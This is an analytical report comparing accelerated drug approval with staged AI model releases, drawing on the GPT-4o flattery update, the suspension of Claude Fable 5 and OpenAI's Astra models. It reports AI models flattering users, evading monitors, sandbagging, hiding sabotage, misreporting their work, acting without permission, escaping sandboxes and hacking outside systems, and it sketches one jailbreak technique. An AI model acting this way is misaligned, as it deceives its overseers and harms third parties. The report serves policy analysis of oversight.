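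The update passed OpenAI's automated tests. The company also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of people on the old one. Users seemed to like the new version. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but no test measured flattery. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's specification for how its models should behave has an entire section against flattery.

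OpenAI released the update despite the testers' doubts and later called this "the wrong call". The A/B test had in effect used a surrogate endpoint, since it measured whether people liked the answers, while OpenAI wanted to know whether the answers were good for them. A bigger test would not have helped, because if people enjoy flattery, asking more of them only makes the same misleading result more precise.

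OpenAI corrected the problem quickly. It monitored use over the weekend and had concluded by Sunday, 27 April, that something was wrong. That night, it changed the hidden instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Users could help because anyone could see the flattery in a single conversation and post it online. OpenAI has not published an estimate of how many people acted on bad advice in those few days, and one would be hard to make.

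OpenAI promised to add tests for flattery and to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when other measurements look good. It also said it might let volunteers try some new versions first. These promises matter because most of the failure happened before release, when the company's own testers had warned it but no rule required it to wait.

### The protest over GPT-4o's retirement

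OpenAI had more trouble withdrawing the model itself. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Many users protested that they relied on GPT-4o for creative work or companionship, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying customers. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and it did so despite another protest.

OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. In a service with several hundred million users, that is several hundred thousand people. By then, families had sued OpenAI, alleging that long conversations with GPT-4o had contributed to suicides. OpenAI has contested these allegations.

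The users who wanted to keep GPT-4o were in a similar position to the women who spoke for bevacizumab and Makena. Their experience was real, but it could not show whether the product was good for them. This problem was worse with GPT-4o, because a model that encourages dependence would also produce loyal users. OpenAI had acknowledged in May 2025 that people were using ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice" much more than they had a year earlier. It could reverse an update within days because the old version was nearly the same product, but removing a model that people had used for more than a year had its own drawbacks.

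### Claude Fable 5 and the order of 12 June

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software. At first, it gave access only to certain government agencies, financial institutions and large software companies. On 9 June, it launched two successors, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Blocks Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access After US Government Directive*. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards to stop people using it for cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was for selected organisations.

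According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private firms and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its launch. Anthropic says they found no universal jailbreak, meaning a trick that defeats the safeguards and would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities.

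Anthropic had said at launch that somebody would probably find a broad jailbreak eventually, and that every model on the market was open to narrower ones. It planned to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive, and to watch for those that succeeded. It therefore required that customers' data be kept for 30 days, which some customers disliked. Anthropic was applying the idea of learning from use to a severe risk, expecting some safeguards to fail and relying partly on catching the failures afterwards.

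On 12 June, three days after the launch, Anthropic received a government directive under export-control powers, which governments normally use to keep sensitive goods and technology from going abroad. The directive barred all foreign nationals from accessing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

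A report from another company prompted the shutdown. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) writes that the company had found a jailbreak and alerted officials who had not taken part in the earlier safety evaluations. The *Wall Street Journal* article he cites identifies the company as Amazon. The part of the government that shut the model down was therefore not the part that had helped test it.

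Anthropic said the directive gave no details of the security concern. From what officials had told it verbally, it understood that the trick was to ask Fable to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws. Anthropic said the demonstration it reviewed had turned up a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. The government did not publish its evidence, so outsiders could not check whether the finding was as trivial as Anthropic claimed.

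### An order without a procedure

The maker of Pepaxto could appeal FDA's proposal to withdraw the drug before the decision took effect, whereas Anthropic received a letter and had to comply at once. An executive order issued ten days earlier had described government testing of AI models as voluntary. Londoño (2026) writes in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* that nothing before the incident had indicated that export controls might follow.

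Londoño writes for the libertarian Cato Institute and opposes government pre-approval of AI models, while Sexton wants to make it mandatory. Both make much the same complaint, that in June the government had published no standard for when a model is too dangerous and settled the matter in private talks. Londoño even prefers FDA's approach in this respect, because FDA has to decide on technical grounds and give reasons.

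Sexton also asks whether the administration was punishing Anthropic, since OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar capabilities and faced no such order. The administration and Anthropic were already in a dispute, which Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, trace to the company's refusal to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. In February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology.

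The dispute makes retaliation plausible but does not establish it. Officials may simply have become alarmed about hacking and used the first legal power they could find. OpenAI soon faced pressure too, and agreed to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners vetted by the government. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* reports that OpenAI hoped to avoid the same treatment as Anthropic, and that it released the model publicly in July after testing and negotiations with the Commerce Department.

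Anthropic argued that withdrawing a model over one narrow jailbreak would, if applied to everyone, "essentially halt all new model deployments". This is probably right, if the jailbreak was as narrow as Anthropic said. The company also said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set by law. In October, it suggested to California's governor that officials should have to ask a court to block a release.

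### The terms of Fable's return

According to Axios, Anthropic and the government negotiated for two and a half weeks with no established rules. On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some government organisations. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the talks had made "significant progress" and that Anthropic had committed to working on standards for security assessments. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Mythos 5 returned to fewer users than before.

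In return, Anthropic strengthened Fable's safeguards and agreed to cooperate more closely with the government, according to MeriTalk. It added a classifier, a separate program that screens what passes between the user and the model, to catch the reported technique. ICT Business' *US Lifts Export Controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 AI Models* reports Anthropic's claim that the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but causes more false alarms. Londoño says Fable now passes requests to weaker models more often.

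The 99% figure measures how well Anthropic fixed one known trick, not how well Fable would withstand the next one. The government never said what level of protection would have been enough, and Sexton writes that the administration did not explain why it lifted the order. Lutnick's letter partly explains the decision by citing "significant progress", but another developer could not learn from that phrase what it would have to do.

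The government removed Fable within hours, and the public learned about the jailbreak from the press. The drug withdrawals were slower and more open. FDA took 30 months to remove Makena after proposing to, and its reasons were public. The reported jailbreak technique may have justified a short suspension of Fable while experts checked it, but nobody has published such a check.

Anthropic has continued to release Fable to the public and Mythos to selected organisations. On 9 November 2026, it announced Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic launches new AI models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, the company said it had tested them for longer and in new ways. In September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for leading developers to slow down. "Pacing is not like pausing," said Dianne Penn, who leads research product management at Anthropic.

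### GPT-6 Astra and its restricted functions

In August 2026, OpenAI slowed the release of its next model, Astra, before anyone ordered it to. It said Astra might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, and it paused some of the work. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) describes this as possibly the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability. In July, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI says Astra was not involved.

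On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explained that the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In one assessment, Astra broke out of a browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the underlying computer. OpenAI, which had set the threshold and run the tests, also judged that its safeguards had reduced the risk enough for release.

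OpenAI staged the 3 September release by user and by function. Organisations in an OpenAI access programme got the model first, and paying ChatGPT customers and software developers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of testers got the most advanced cyber functions, which OpenAI planned to extend later to more people who defend computer systems.

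OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, ten attempts would give a 59% chance that at least one got past the model's own refusals. Real attempts are not independent, but this arithmetic explains why OpenAI did not rely on refusals alone and also used defences such as classifiers and account monitoring.

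Another test, modelled on the Hugging Face break-in, gave the models very hard tasks and an opportunity to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried this in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. Two days later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 48% for Sol in what seems to be the same test or a close variant. OpenAI's first post does not give the number of runs, so readers cannot work out how high Astra's true rate of cheating could be.

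### What outside tests and monitoring showed

The UK AI Security Institute found in simulations that Astra was more likely than Sol or the older GPT-5.5 to carry out an unauthorised supply-chain attack, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Such an attack plants harmful code in software that other people install. The institute stressed that its tests did not attack any real system.

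OpenAI had called Astra its "most aligned" model, meaning the one most likely to act as people intend. OpenAI's results and the institute's can both be correct, because the model may stay within its boundaries in one kind of task but not in another. The comparison nonetheless shows why one developer's tests are insufficient.

Astra, like other recent models, writes out its reasoning before it answers, and OpenAI's monitoring systems read this text for signs of misconduct. OpenAI did disclose an important weakness at launch, reporting in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught, and it sometimes hid sabotage.

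These findings come from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to hide, and OpenAI said it had not seen Astra conceal its reasoning inside ordinary-looking text. The company has little reason to exaggerate such a problem, so the admission is more credible than its favourable figures. The admission also affects the case for learning from use, because OpenAI now monitors all outside use of Astra where the model operates other tools. If newer models become better at hiding what they do, that monitoring will yield less reliable evidence just as the models become more dangerous.

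### GPT-6.1 Astra, shelved before release

OpenAI announced on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, an improved version of its model, in October as planned. The new model was better at writing and at long tasks with little human help, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026). But in internal tests it was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes gave false accounts of what it had and had not done. It also went ahead with work without asking permission and tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe.

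Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and reporting its work (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Jain said OpenAI had been trying to rid models of "laziness", the habit of giving up when a task gets hard, but that a model trained to persist may also keep going when it should stop and ask.

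These findings come only from OpenAI. The *Wall Street Journal* reported them first and CNBC confirmed the decision, but both relied on the company, and no outside tester has published results for the model. Still, OpenAI gave up a planned product a day before its annual developers' conference, which it had little reason to do if the tests had found no problems. In May 2025, after the GPT-4o update, OpenAI had promised to let deception and similar behaviour block a launch even when other results looked good, and it seems to have kept that promise with GPT-6.1 Astra.

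OpenAI was also under heavy scrutiny that month, so it is hard to know whether it would have done the same in a quieter month. On 20 September, a different model in training had escaped its sealed environment and contacted a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later, Mint reports. It then paused the training and testing of its most capable models, along with their use of tools.

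OpenAI planned to reuse the underlying model in further training and to study why the problems had arisen. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra. By then it had cut off its models' internet access and resumed training, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

OpenAI also tightened its limits on risky cyber requests with GPT-6.2. According to ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6.2 Astra」発表 表計算やスライドに強いシゴデキAI*, the company says GPT-6.2 is its first publicly released model to reach the High level for AI self-improvement, a measure of how far a model can speed up AI research. As with the Critical rating for hacking, OpenAI made that judgement using its own tests and its own threshold.

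## Why confirmation comes late, and when early release still pays

OpenAI began reversing the flattering GPT-4o update within four days, and the US government had Fable 5 switched off three days after its launch. Drug regulators have usually been much slower, often because they were waiting for a late trial. *Timing of Confirmatory Trials for Drugs Granted Accelerated Approval* (Deshmukh, Kesselheim and Rome, 2023) compared FDA's deadlines with what companies delivered for drugs approved between January 2012 and July 2021. By September 2021, 100 of the trials were finished or due, and 54 of those were late. Half of the late trials had satisfied FDA by then, a median of one year after the deadline. Another 24 were still incomplete, a median of 1.8 years overdue.

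The deadlines were not tight. FDA gave companies a median of 3.5 years, and Skydel and colleagues note that the agency often allows more than twice the time needed to measure a trial's main outcome. Among cancer trials, 39 of 84 were late, compared with 15 of 16 trials in other diseases. Sixteen trials is a small sample, but the result fits the histories of Makena and midodrine.

### Sales during the trial

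A company that sells a drug during the confirmatory trial earns money whatever the trial shows. In Skydel and colleagues' sample, Medicare and Medicaid spent $11.1 billion on 22 drugs before FDA converted them to regular approval, and $5.8 billion on 15 drugs that FDA had not converted by the end of 2020. Three of those 15 accounted for at least $1 billion each.

But confirmation pays too, since spending on most of the converted drugs rose afterwards. Some of that growth came from new uses. The FDA approved further indications for 17 of the 22 converted drugs, but for only three of the 16 others in the sample. A company that expects a good result therefore has a strong reason to finish its trial, while one with doubts may prefer another year of sales. So the incentive is weakest for the drugs that most need checking.

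Eteplirsen is probably the clearest case of late confirmation, since it is still on sale after ten years and its trial is running late. The breast cancer drugs in Naci and colleagues' study fit the same pattern. Indications without a survival benefit took an average of 36.4 months to be converted or withdrawn, compared with 16.3 months for those with one. There were only six of these indications, though, and trials of weak drugs take longer even when the company hurries.

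Something similar happened with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google offered widely for three weeks before publishing any safety report. When Anthropic could not sell Fable, it had a new safeguard ready and the model back on the market in less than three weeks. The comparison is loose because writing a report and blocking a jailbreak are different jobs, but a company seems to work faster when its sales depend on the result.

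### Patients who can get the drug anyway

FDA warns in its January 2025 draft guidance that randomised trials, especially those with a placebo, may be hard to run if they are not under way when the drug is approved. The problem is worst when the trial needs the same patients the drug is approved to treat. Makena's maker had to recruit mostly abroad, and in Ocaliva's COBALT trial, 16% of the placebo group went on to take the marketed drug.

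Companies are not always to blame for such delays. *Towards a coordinated approach for managing accelerated patient access*, a paper on an international workshop, reports regulators' view that patients may reasonably refuse to risk being given an inert or inferior treatment. A doctor may also think it wrong to ask them to take that risk.

Researchers have met the same refusal in studies of AI. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested how much AI tools speed up software developers. It concluded that its data were unreliable, mainly because more developers had declined to take part rather than work without AI. METR thinks this makes its estimate of the speed-up too low, presumably because the people who gain most from AI are the least willing to give it up. It had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have kept some developers away.

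METR was measuring productivity rather than safety, but a study of how chatbots affect lonely users would face the same difficulty. A developer can avoid part of it with an A/B test like the one OpenAI ran on the GPT-4o update, in which nobody has to give up AI. But because both groups still use AI, the test cannot show how they would fare without it.

### Trials that had not begun

Of the causes of late confirmation, the one whose effect is best measured is a confirmatory trial that had not started by the time of accelerated approval. Of the 102 cancer indications that Tibau and colleagues followed to full approval, the 21 with no confirmatory trial running when FDA granted accelerated approval took a median of 5.59 years to reach full approval, compared with 2.78 years for the other 81. Including withdrawn indications hardly changes the gap, and the 2018 analysis of cancer drugs found a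 similar one.

Not all of those 2.8 years would disappear if every company started early. Tibau and colleagues also found that drugs with low benefit in their original trials took longer to convert (3.81 years against 2.37). Some of the gap may therefore come from companies starting sooner on drugs that look promising.

Aducanumab is the extreme case, with a 2030 deadline for confirmation. Starting a confirmatory trial before approval does not always ensure timely results, as Makena showed, and Tibau and colleagues suggest that the FDA might require companies to complete recruitment before approval.

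Anthropic already had a plan to look for jailbreaks when it launched Fable, whereas OpenAI promised a test for flattery only after the GPT-4o update had gone wrong. Neither developer publicly committed to answering a stated question by a fixed date, so outsiders could not have known whether an answer was late.

### Sanctions, and the users who resist them

FDA told the inspector general that withdrawing an accelerated approval is "lengthy and contentious", according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. Withdrawing Makena, for example, took 30 months. *US Food and Drug Administration Accelerated Approval Program for Nononcology Drug Indications* covers 57 indications outside cancer, one of which stayed on the market for 136 months before being withdrawn for lack of evidence that it worked. In a 2025 report quoted by Pharmacy Times (2025), the inspector general called the confirmatory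 trial FDA's "primary guardrail" and said it had been "limited in execution".

Procedure is only part of the problem. In *Informing a decision framework*, Claxton, Palmer and colleagues (2012) concluded that NICE, the body that decides which treatments Britain's National Health Service should offer, could not credibly threaten to remove a treatment just because a company had failed to do the research. Removal would harm patients because of the company's delay, and the company knows it. FDA threatened to withdraw midodrine over missing research and gave way within weeks.

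Skydel and colleagues list resistance from patients and doctors among the suggested barriers to enforcement, but nobody seems to have measured how much delay it causes. In the four cancer uses that Catherine Hwang's team studied, most doctors cut back on a drug after its trial failed, so resistance is not universal. It seems strongest where patients have few or no alternatives, as with midodrine. Pepaxto had several alternatives, and its withdrawal caused much less protest.

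GPT-4o's users kept it available for six more months even though OpenAI was offering them a newer model, so a lack of alternatives cannot be the only reason users resist a withdrawal. The order against Fable removed the whole model from everyone over one reported technique, which made it as blunt as a drug withdrawal, though far quicker. Google faced only criticism over its late report. In 2025 and 2026, then, a developer could expect either no penalty or a complete shutdown.

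### Duties without an owner

The inspector general named changes in a drug's ownership as a common reason for late trials, according to Medical Economics. Makena had five owners, and after Shire left the market, nobody selling midodrine had a duty to study it. No one has published a count of how many trials were late for this reason.

None of the AI releases had this problem, because Google, OpenAI and Anthropic kept their models on their own servers and remained answerable for them. It could easily arise if a developer publishes a model's weights. Anyone can then run or alter the model, much as any generic company could sell midodrine, and no one in particular has to study how people use it.

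The inspector general's report also cites changes in the standard of care as a cause, according to BioPharma Dive. A trial can become irrelevant if doctors stop using the treatment it compares the drug with. This is a much bigger problem for AI. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 eleven weeks after GPT-6, so a study lasting even six months would probably report on a model that few people still used.

### Approval with research, or only in research

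Because approval makes some research harder, a regulator or insurer should ask whether the research can still happen before it approves a product. Claxton, Palmer and colleagues (2016), in *A Comprehensive Algorithm for Approval of Health Technologies*, turned this idea into a test. They distinguish "approval with research", in which every suitable patient can have the treatment while a study runs, from "only in research", in which patients can have it only by joining the study. The choice depends on seven questions:

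1. Is the treatment likely to do more good than the same money would do for other patients?
2. Would approval involve large costs that nobody can recover later?
3. Does more research look worthwhile?
4. Can researchers still do that research after approval?
5. Will time settle other uncertainties, such as the future price?
6. Is the research worth what it costs?
7. Is early approval worth more than what it gives up?

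If a treatment looks worthwhile but nobody could run the trial after approval, regulators must choose between today's patients, who would gain from early access, and later patients, who would gain from the evidence. If the evidence would do more good than early access, the treatment should be available only in research. By this reasoning, the FDA should probably have waited to approve Makena until its trial had finished recruiting. Requiring companies to finish recruiting before approval changes the answer to the fourth question, because approval can do less damage to a trial that has already enrolled its patients.

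Costs that can't be recovered may justify "only in research" even when the trial could continue after approval. Claxton and colleagues give the examples of a hospital buying equipment it would have to scrap if the trial failed, and a treatment whose early costs are recovered only after years of better health. Patients with a chronic disease can often wait for the result and be treated later, but patients with an acute illness cannot. Elevidys is a hard case because the infusion is irreversible, but the boys it treats lose muscle while they wait.

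The test can also favour approval. Some evidence, such as the rate of a rare side effect, may appear only when many people use a treatment. Claxton and colleagues would then allow approval with research even for a treatment that does not look worth its cost, provided the evidence is worth more than the expected loss. This is the best version of the argument for learning from use, but it requires someone to show that the research depends on approval and will be done.

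If there is enough doubt about whether a treatment works or is safe, "only in research" may be the right decision even when the treatment is free. The same should apply to free chatbots.

Medicare's rule for aducanumab was close to "only in research", and Biogen abandoned the trial. Claxton and colleagues expect a predictable policy to work better, because companies would know in advance that they could do the research earlier, cut the price or accept a small market until the results came in. That seems plausible, but a small company might not be able to afford earlier research.

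Staged release of an AI model is like "only in research" in that few people get the full model at first, but the similarity is often superficial. Neither Anthropic with Mythos nor OpenAI with Astra's hacking functions published a question that the restricted period had to answer before access could widen. Without such a question, a developer limits the possible harm but may learn little that helps with the next decision.

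### A simple model of the choice

A short formula shows how delays affect the choice between releasing a product early and waiting for proof. Its values are illustrative, not estimates for any real drug or AI model. Let p be the chance that the product works, B its yearly benefit if it works, and H its yearly harm if it doesn't. Let T0 be the number of years until proof if the regulator withholds the product, T1 the number of years if the company sells it in the meantime, and w the number of years between proof of failure and withdrawal.

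If the product works, early release gives users T0 years of benefit that they would otherwise have missed. If it fails, they suffer the harm until the trial ends and the regulator acts, which takes T1 + w years. Releasing first is better when

p·B·T0 > (1−p)·H·(T1+w)

The table sets B and H to 1 throughout, so the harm from a year on a failed product equals the benefit from a year on a good one.

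| Illustration | p | T0 | T1 | w | Expected gain | Expected loss | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial under way, quick withdrawal | 0.6 | 3 | 3 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.4 | Release |
| Late trial, slow withdrawal | 0.6 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 1.8 | 3.2 | Wait |
| Delays as long as Makena's | 0.6 | 3 | 8 | 4 | 1.8 | 4.8 | Wait |
| Proof would come sooner without sales | 0.6 | 1.6 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.96 | 1.4 | Wait |
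| Less likely to work | 0.3 | 3 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 2.45 | Wait |
| More likely to work, long delays | 0.8 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 2.4 | 1.6 | Release |

The first two rows describe the same product, but the trial and the regulator are slower in the second, which is enough to reverse the answer. With p at 0.6 and T0 at 3, early release is better if failed products leave the market within 4.5 years on average. In Tibau and colleagues' data, the median withdrawn cancer indication lasted 3.82 years, but a quarter lasted 7.89 years or more, and a few very long cases raise the average. Taking the mean of the median and the two quartiles gives a rough estimate of 4.8 years for that average, slightly over the limit.

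The value of p depends heavily on what counts as working. Roughly 80% of the accelerated approvals with a known outcome were converted to regular approval, but only 27 of Naci and colleagues' 90 cancer indications had a proven survival benefit. The table's values of 0.8 and 0.3 are close to these two rates. The lower value is too harsh for most cancer drugs, because a drug that does not extend life may still help patients, or its only harms may be wasted money and side effects.

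Estimates of T0 vary just as much. Accelerated approval saved about 4.5 years according to the analysis of drugs outside cancer. For cancer drugs, *Special FDA designations for drug development* cites an estimate of 3.9 years, but also a study in which surrogate endpoints shortened trials by only 11 to 19 months. The longer figures are probably too high if they run to the actual date of full approval, because early sales may have slowed the trial. If T0 is 19 months, as in the table's fourth row, waiting is better than early release even with a prompt trial and a prompt withdrawal.

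Naci and colleagues estimated the extra cost to Medicare with early access capped at 17 months, the median length of a confirmatory trial. The cap lowered the cost from about $263,000 to about $179,000 per year of life gained, because access after 17 months had produced less health for the money.

### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that every product either clearly succeeds or clearly fails and that the trial correctly identifies which, but COBALT might have missed a real benefit. It also assumes that the number of users stays constant, although sales of most drugs grow. It treats all users as stopping on the day of withdrawal, but doctors often stop prescribing earlier, which makes the actual loss smaller than the calculated one. The formula omits the product's cost unless B and H include it.

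The assumption most favorable to waiting is that the company will finish the trial without any sales. Janet Woodcock thought Sarepta would run out of money if FDA refused eteplirsen. If she was right, T0 for that drug was very long, and the case for release was much stronger than if T0 were three years. A regulator has to guess whether a company that says it would run out of money is telling the truth.

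B needs more care for AI than for drugs. Many patients who took an early drug had no good alternative, but people who wait for a new model usually have the previous one. When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1, its customers kept GPT-6, so they lost only the improvement. But a developer can also make T1 + w very short. OpenAI took about five days to release the GPT-4o update, notice the flattery and restore the old version. Suppose two more weeks of testing would have caught the problem, and p was again 0.6. Release would still have been the better choice unless the harm from a day of flattery was more than about four times the benefit from a day of a good update.

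### Harm that cannot be undone

Withdrawal ends the harm in the formula, which is wrong for a product like Elevidys. Let D be the size of a permanent harm, in the same units as B and H, and q the extra chance that it happens because the product came out early. Release is then better only when

p·B·T0 > (1−p)·H·(T1+w) + q·D

In the table's first row, the gain exceeded the loss by 0.4, so q·D has to stay below 0.4. A 5% chance of permanent harm would cancel the advantage if the harm were equivalent to losing eight years of the product's benefit, as would a 0.4% chance if it were equivalent to losing a hundred years. This term doesn't depend on whether the product fails, because a product can work well for most users and still do permanent harm to others.

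Quick action by the regulator helps less here. It shortens w and limits how many more people are exposed, but it cannot reduce harm that has already happened. Waiting helps only if the extra research would have found the danger. A longer trial of Elevidys with just as few boys who could not walk might still have missed the liver failures. In such cases q is small because waiting would not have prevented much, and a larger trial in the right patients is the better remedy.

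The formula also adds up gains and losses as if they fell on the same people. This is mostly harmless for drugs, since the patients who may benefit are also those who may suffer. But if someone uses an AI model to break into a hospital's computers, the harm falls on patients who may never have used the model. A developer that counts only its own customers would leave out most of D.

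## Which AI harms deployment can reveal and reverse

OpenAI could restore the old version of GPT-4o, but nobody could remove Elevidys from the boys who had received it. How much a developer can wait to learn from a model's use depends largely on whether ordinary use would reveal the harm and whether anyone could then stop it.

| Harm | Would ordinary use reveal it? | Could anyone then stop it? |
|---|---|---|
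| A bad update to a model on the developer's own servers | Yes, often within days | Yes, by restoring the old version |
| Slow effects on users, such as dependence | Only with a long comparison | Partly, because some damage would remain |
| Help with a biological weapon | Probably not before an attack | No |
| Misuse of a model whose weights are public | Partly, through its effects | No, because people keep their copies |
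| Harm during the developer's own tests | No, because there are no users yet | Only if the developer notices |

### Bad updates and slow effects

GPT-4o's flattery was easy to notice, but problems in other bad updates would be harder to see. If a new version became slightly worse at warning about dangerous combinations of medicines, its answers would look as confident as before, and few users could tell. The developer could restore the old version, but would first have to think to check for the problem.

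Slow effects on users are even harder to detect. Talking to a chatbot every evening for a year may make someone lonelier, but lonely people may also be more likely to do so. Doctors had the same difficulty telling the harm caused by obeticholic acid from the illness it treated. Without a comparison group, widespread use of a chatbot would produce many distressing accounts but little knowledge of how common the harm is.

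A developer could make the comparison with an A/B test, for example by giving a randomly chosen group a version that encourages people to see their friends, then asking them and users of the ordinary version about their lives after six months. If users of the ordinary version were doing worse, the developer could change it, but that would not restore friendships people had lost in the meantime.

### Weapons and public weights

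AI help with a biological weapon is rare and hidden. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a serious biological attack is 1% a year and a new model doubles it. A year without an attack would then be 98% likely, compared with 99% if the model had made no difference. With any risk this small, a year without an attack is almost no evidence that the model is safe. Researchers can learn about a drug's rare side effects by counting cases among many patients, but a single biological attack could be catastrophic.

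The developer might find some attempts in its records, because some people ask for dangerous help openly. Careful people may look like students or researchers, so the attempts a developer catches are probably the least competent ones. Closing an account does not erase what its owner has learned. In the last section's formula, this harm belongs in the permanent term, where even a small added probability can outweigh years of ordinary benefit.

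Releasing a model's weights makes other harms permanent too. The developer has no logs of how people use their copies and cannot restore an earlier version on somebody else's computer. Writing for METR (2026), a member of the team that ran the laboratory trial described below accepts that developers might release a model first and run slow, careful studies afterwards, but only if they can still tighten its safeguards. He excludes releases that nobody can roll back and cases where the stakes between studies are too high.

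Keeping weights private may only delay public access to similar models, since other developers publish theirs. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines more than 50 benchmarks (standard tests of ability) into one index. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released with public weights in June 2026, scored 152.7, between two American models available only through their developers' services, GPT-5 Pro from October 2025 (150.5) and Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.4). The margins of error are several points wide, but the comparison suggests a lag of roughly seven or eight months. A developer that withdraws a dangerous model may therefore have less than a year before a similar one is free to download.

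### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, several models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face's. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to a research model used only internally. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents also reached other outsiders' systems, including those of a customer of the cloud computing company Modal Labs.

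Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know at the time that its agents were attacking Hugging Face. A security tool had alerted the company to suspicious activity on 27 June, but on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue.

Staged release could not have prevented this, because OpenAI had not released the model responsible. More testing before release is not necessarily safer either, since OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the evaluation. In the US, a drug company needs FDA clearance to give an experimental drug to people, years before the agency decides whether the company may sell it. A US AI developer needs no comparable permission to test a new model internally.

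### How a model differs from a drug

A drug's label specifies a disease, a group of patients and a dose, so FDA can weigh benefit against risk for one indication at a time, as it did with bevacizumab. People use the same general AI model to write school essays, repair software and ask about chest pain, as often as they like. The model has no indication, so regulators have no natural set of uses over which to compare its benefits and risks.

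Harm to non-users is also hard to record. A pensioner who loses her savings to a fraudster using an AI-generated voice will not appear in the developer's user surveys. Vaccines are the closest parallel among medicines, since they also affect people who don't take them, mostly for the better.

People unaffected by AI are also hard to find. To create a comparison group for their laboratory trial, researchers had to block AI tools on the participants' computers and on the network, including the AI summaries in search engines. Four of the 76 people in that group still reported occasionally using AI to help them study. Nobody could block AI this way across a whole country, and people who avoid AI are exposed to harms like AI-enabled fraud too.

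Finally, some people try to make AI models fail. No one is trying to cause liver injury in patients who take a drug, so the rate of injury in a good trial is a fair guide to the rate in similar patients later. The failure rate of an AI safeguard depends on who is trying to defeat it. Even if testers fail in three thousand attempts, the next attacker's chance of success may still be above one in a thousand, because that attacker may know something the testers did not. Once one person publishes a method that works, thousands can copy it. Bacteria similarly evolve resistance to antibiotics, but that usually takes much longer.

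### Where approval regulation fits AI poorly

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, examined whether governments could regulate frontier models as FDA regulates drugs. They define approval regulation as a system in which a regulator makes a company test its product and uses the results to decide whether the company may take the next step. They argue that the power to refuse approval lets a regulator dictate how companies test. It also encourages good behaviour more generally, because companies earn most from their newest products and will need the regulator's approval again.

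This works for drugs because the regulator knows what the product is, who makes it and roughly what can go wrong, and can see when a company runs a trial. Carpenter and Ezell find each of these conditions weaker in AI.

The first problem is deciding what counts as one product. Another company can retrain a model slightly or connect it to new tools, and either change may alter its risks. It is unclear when the altered model needs its own approval. Reports about differently modified models also may not be comparable, whereas FDA can combine the experience of thousands of patients because they all took the same molecule.

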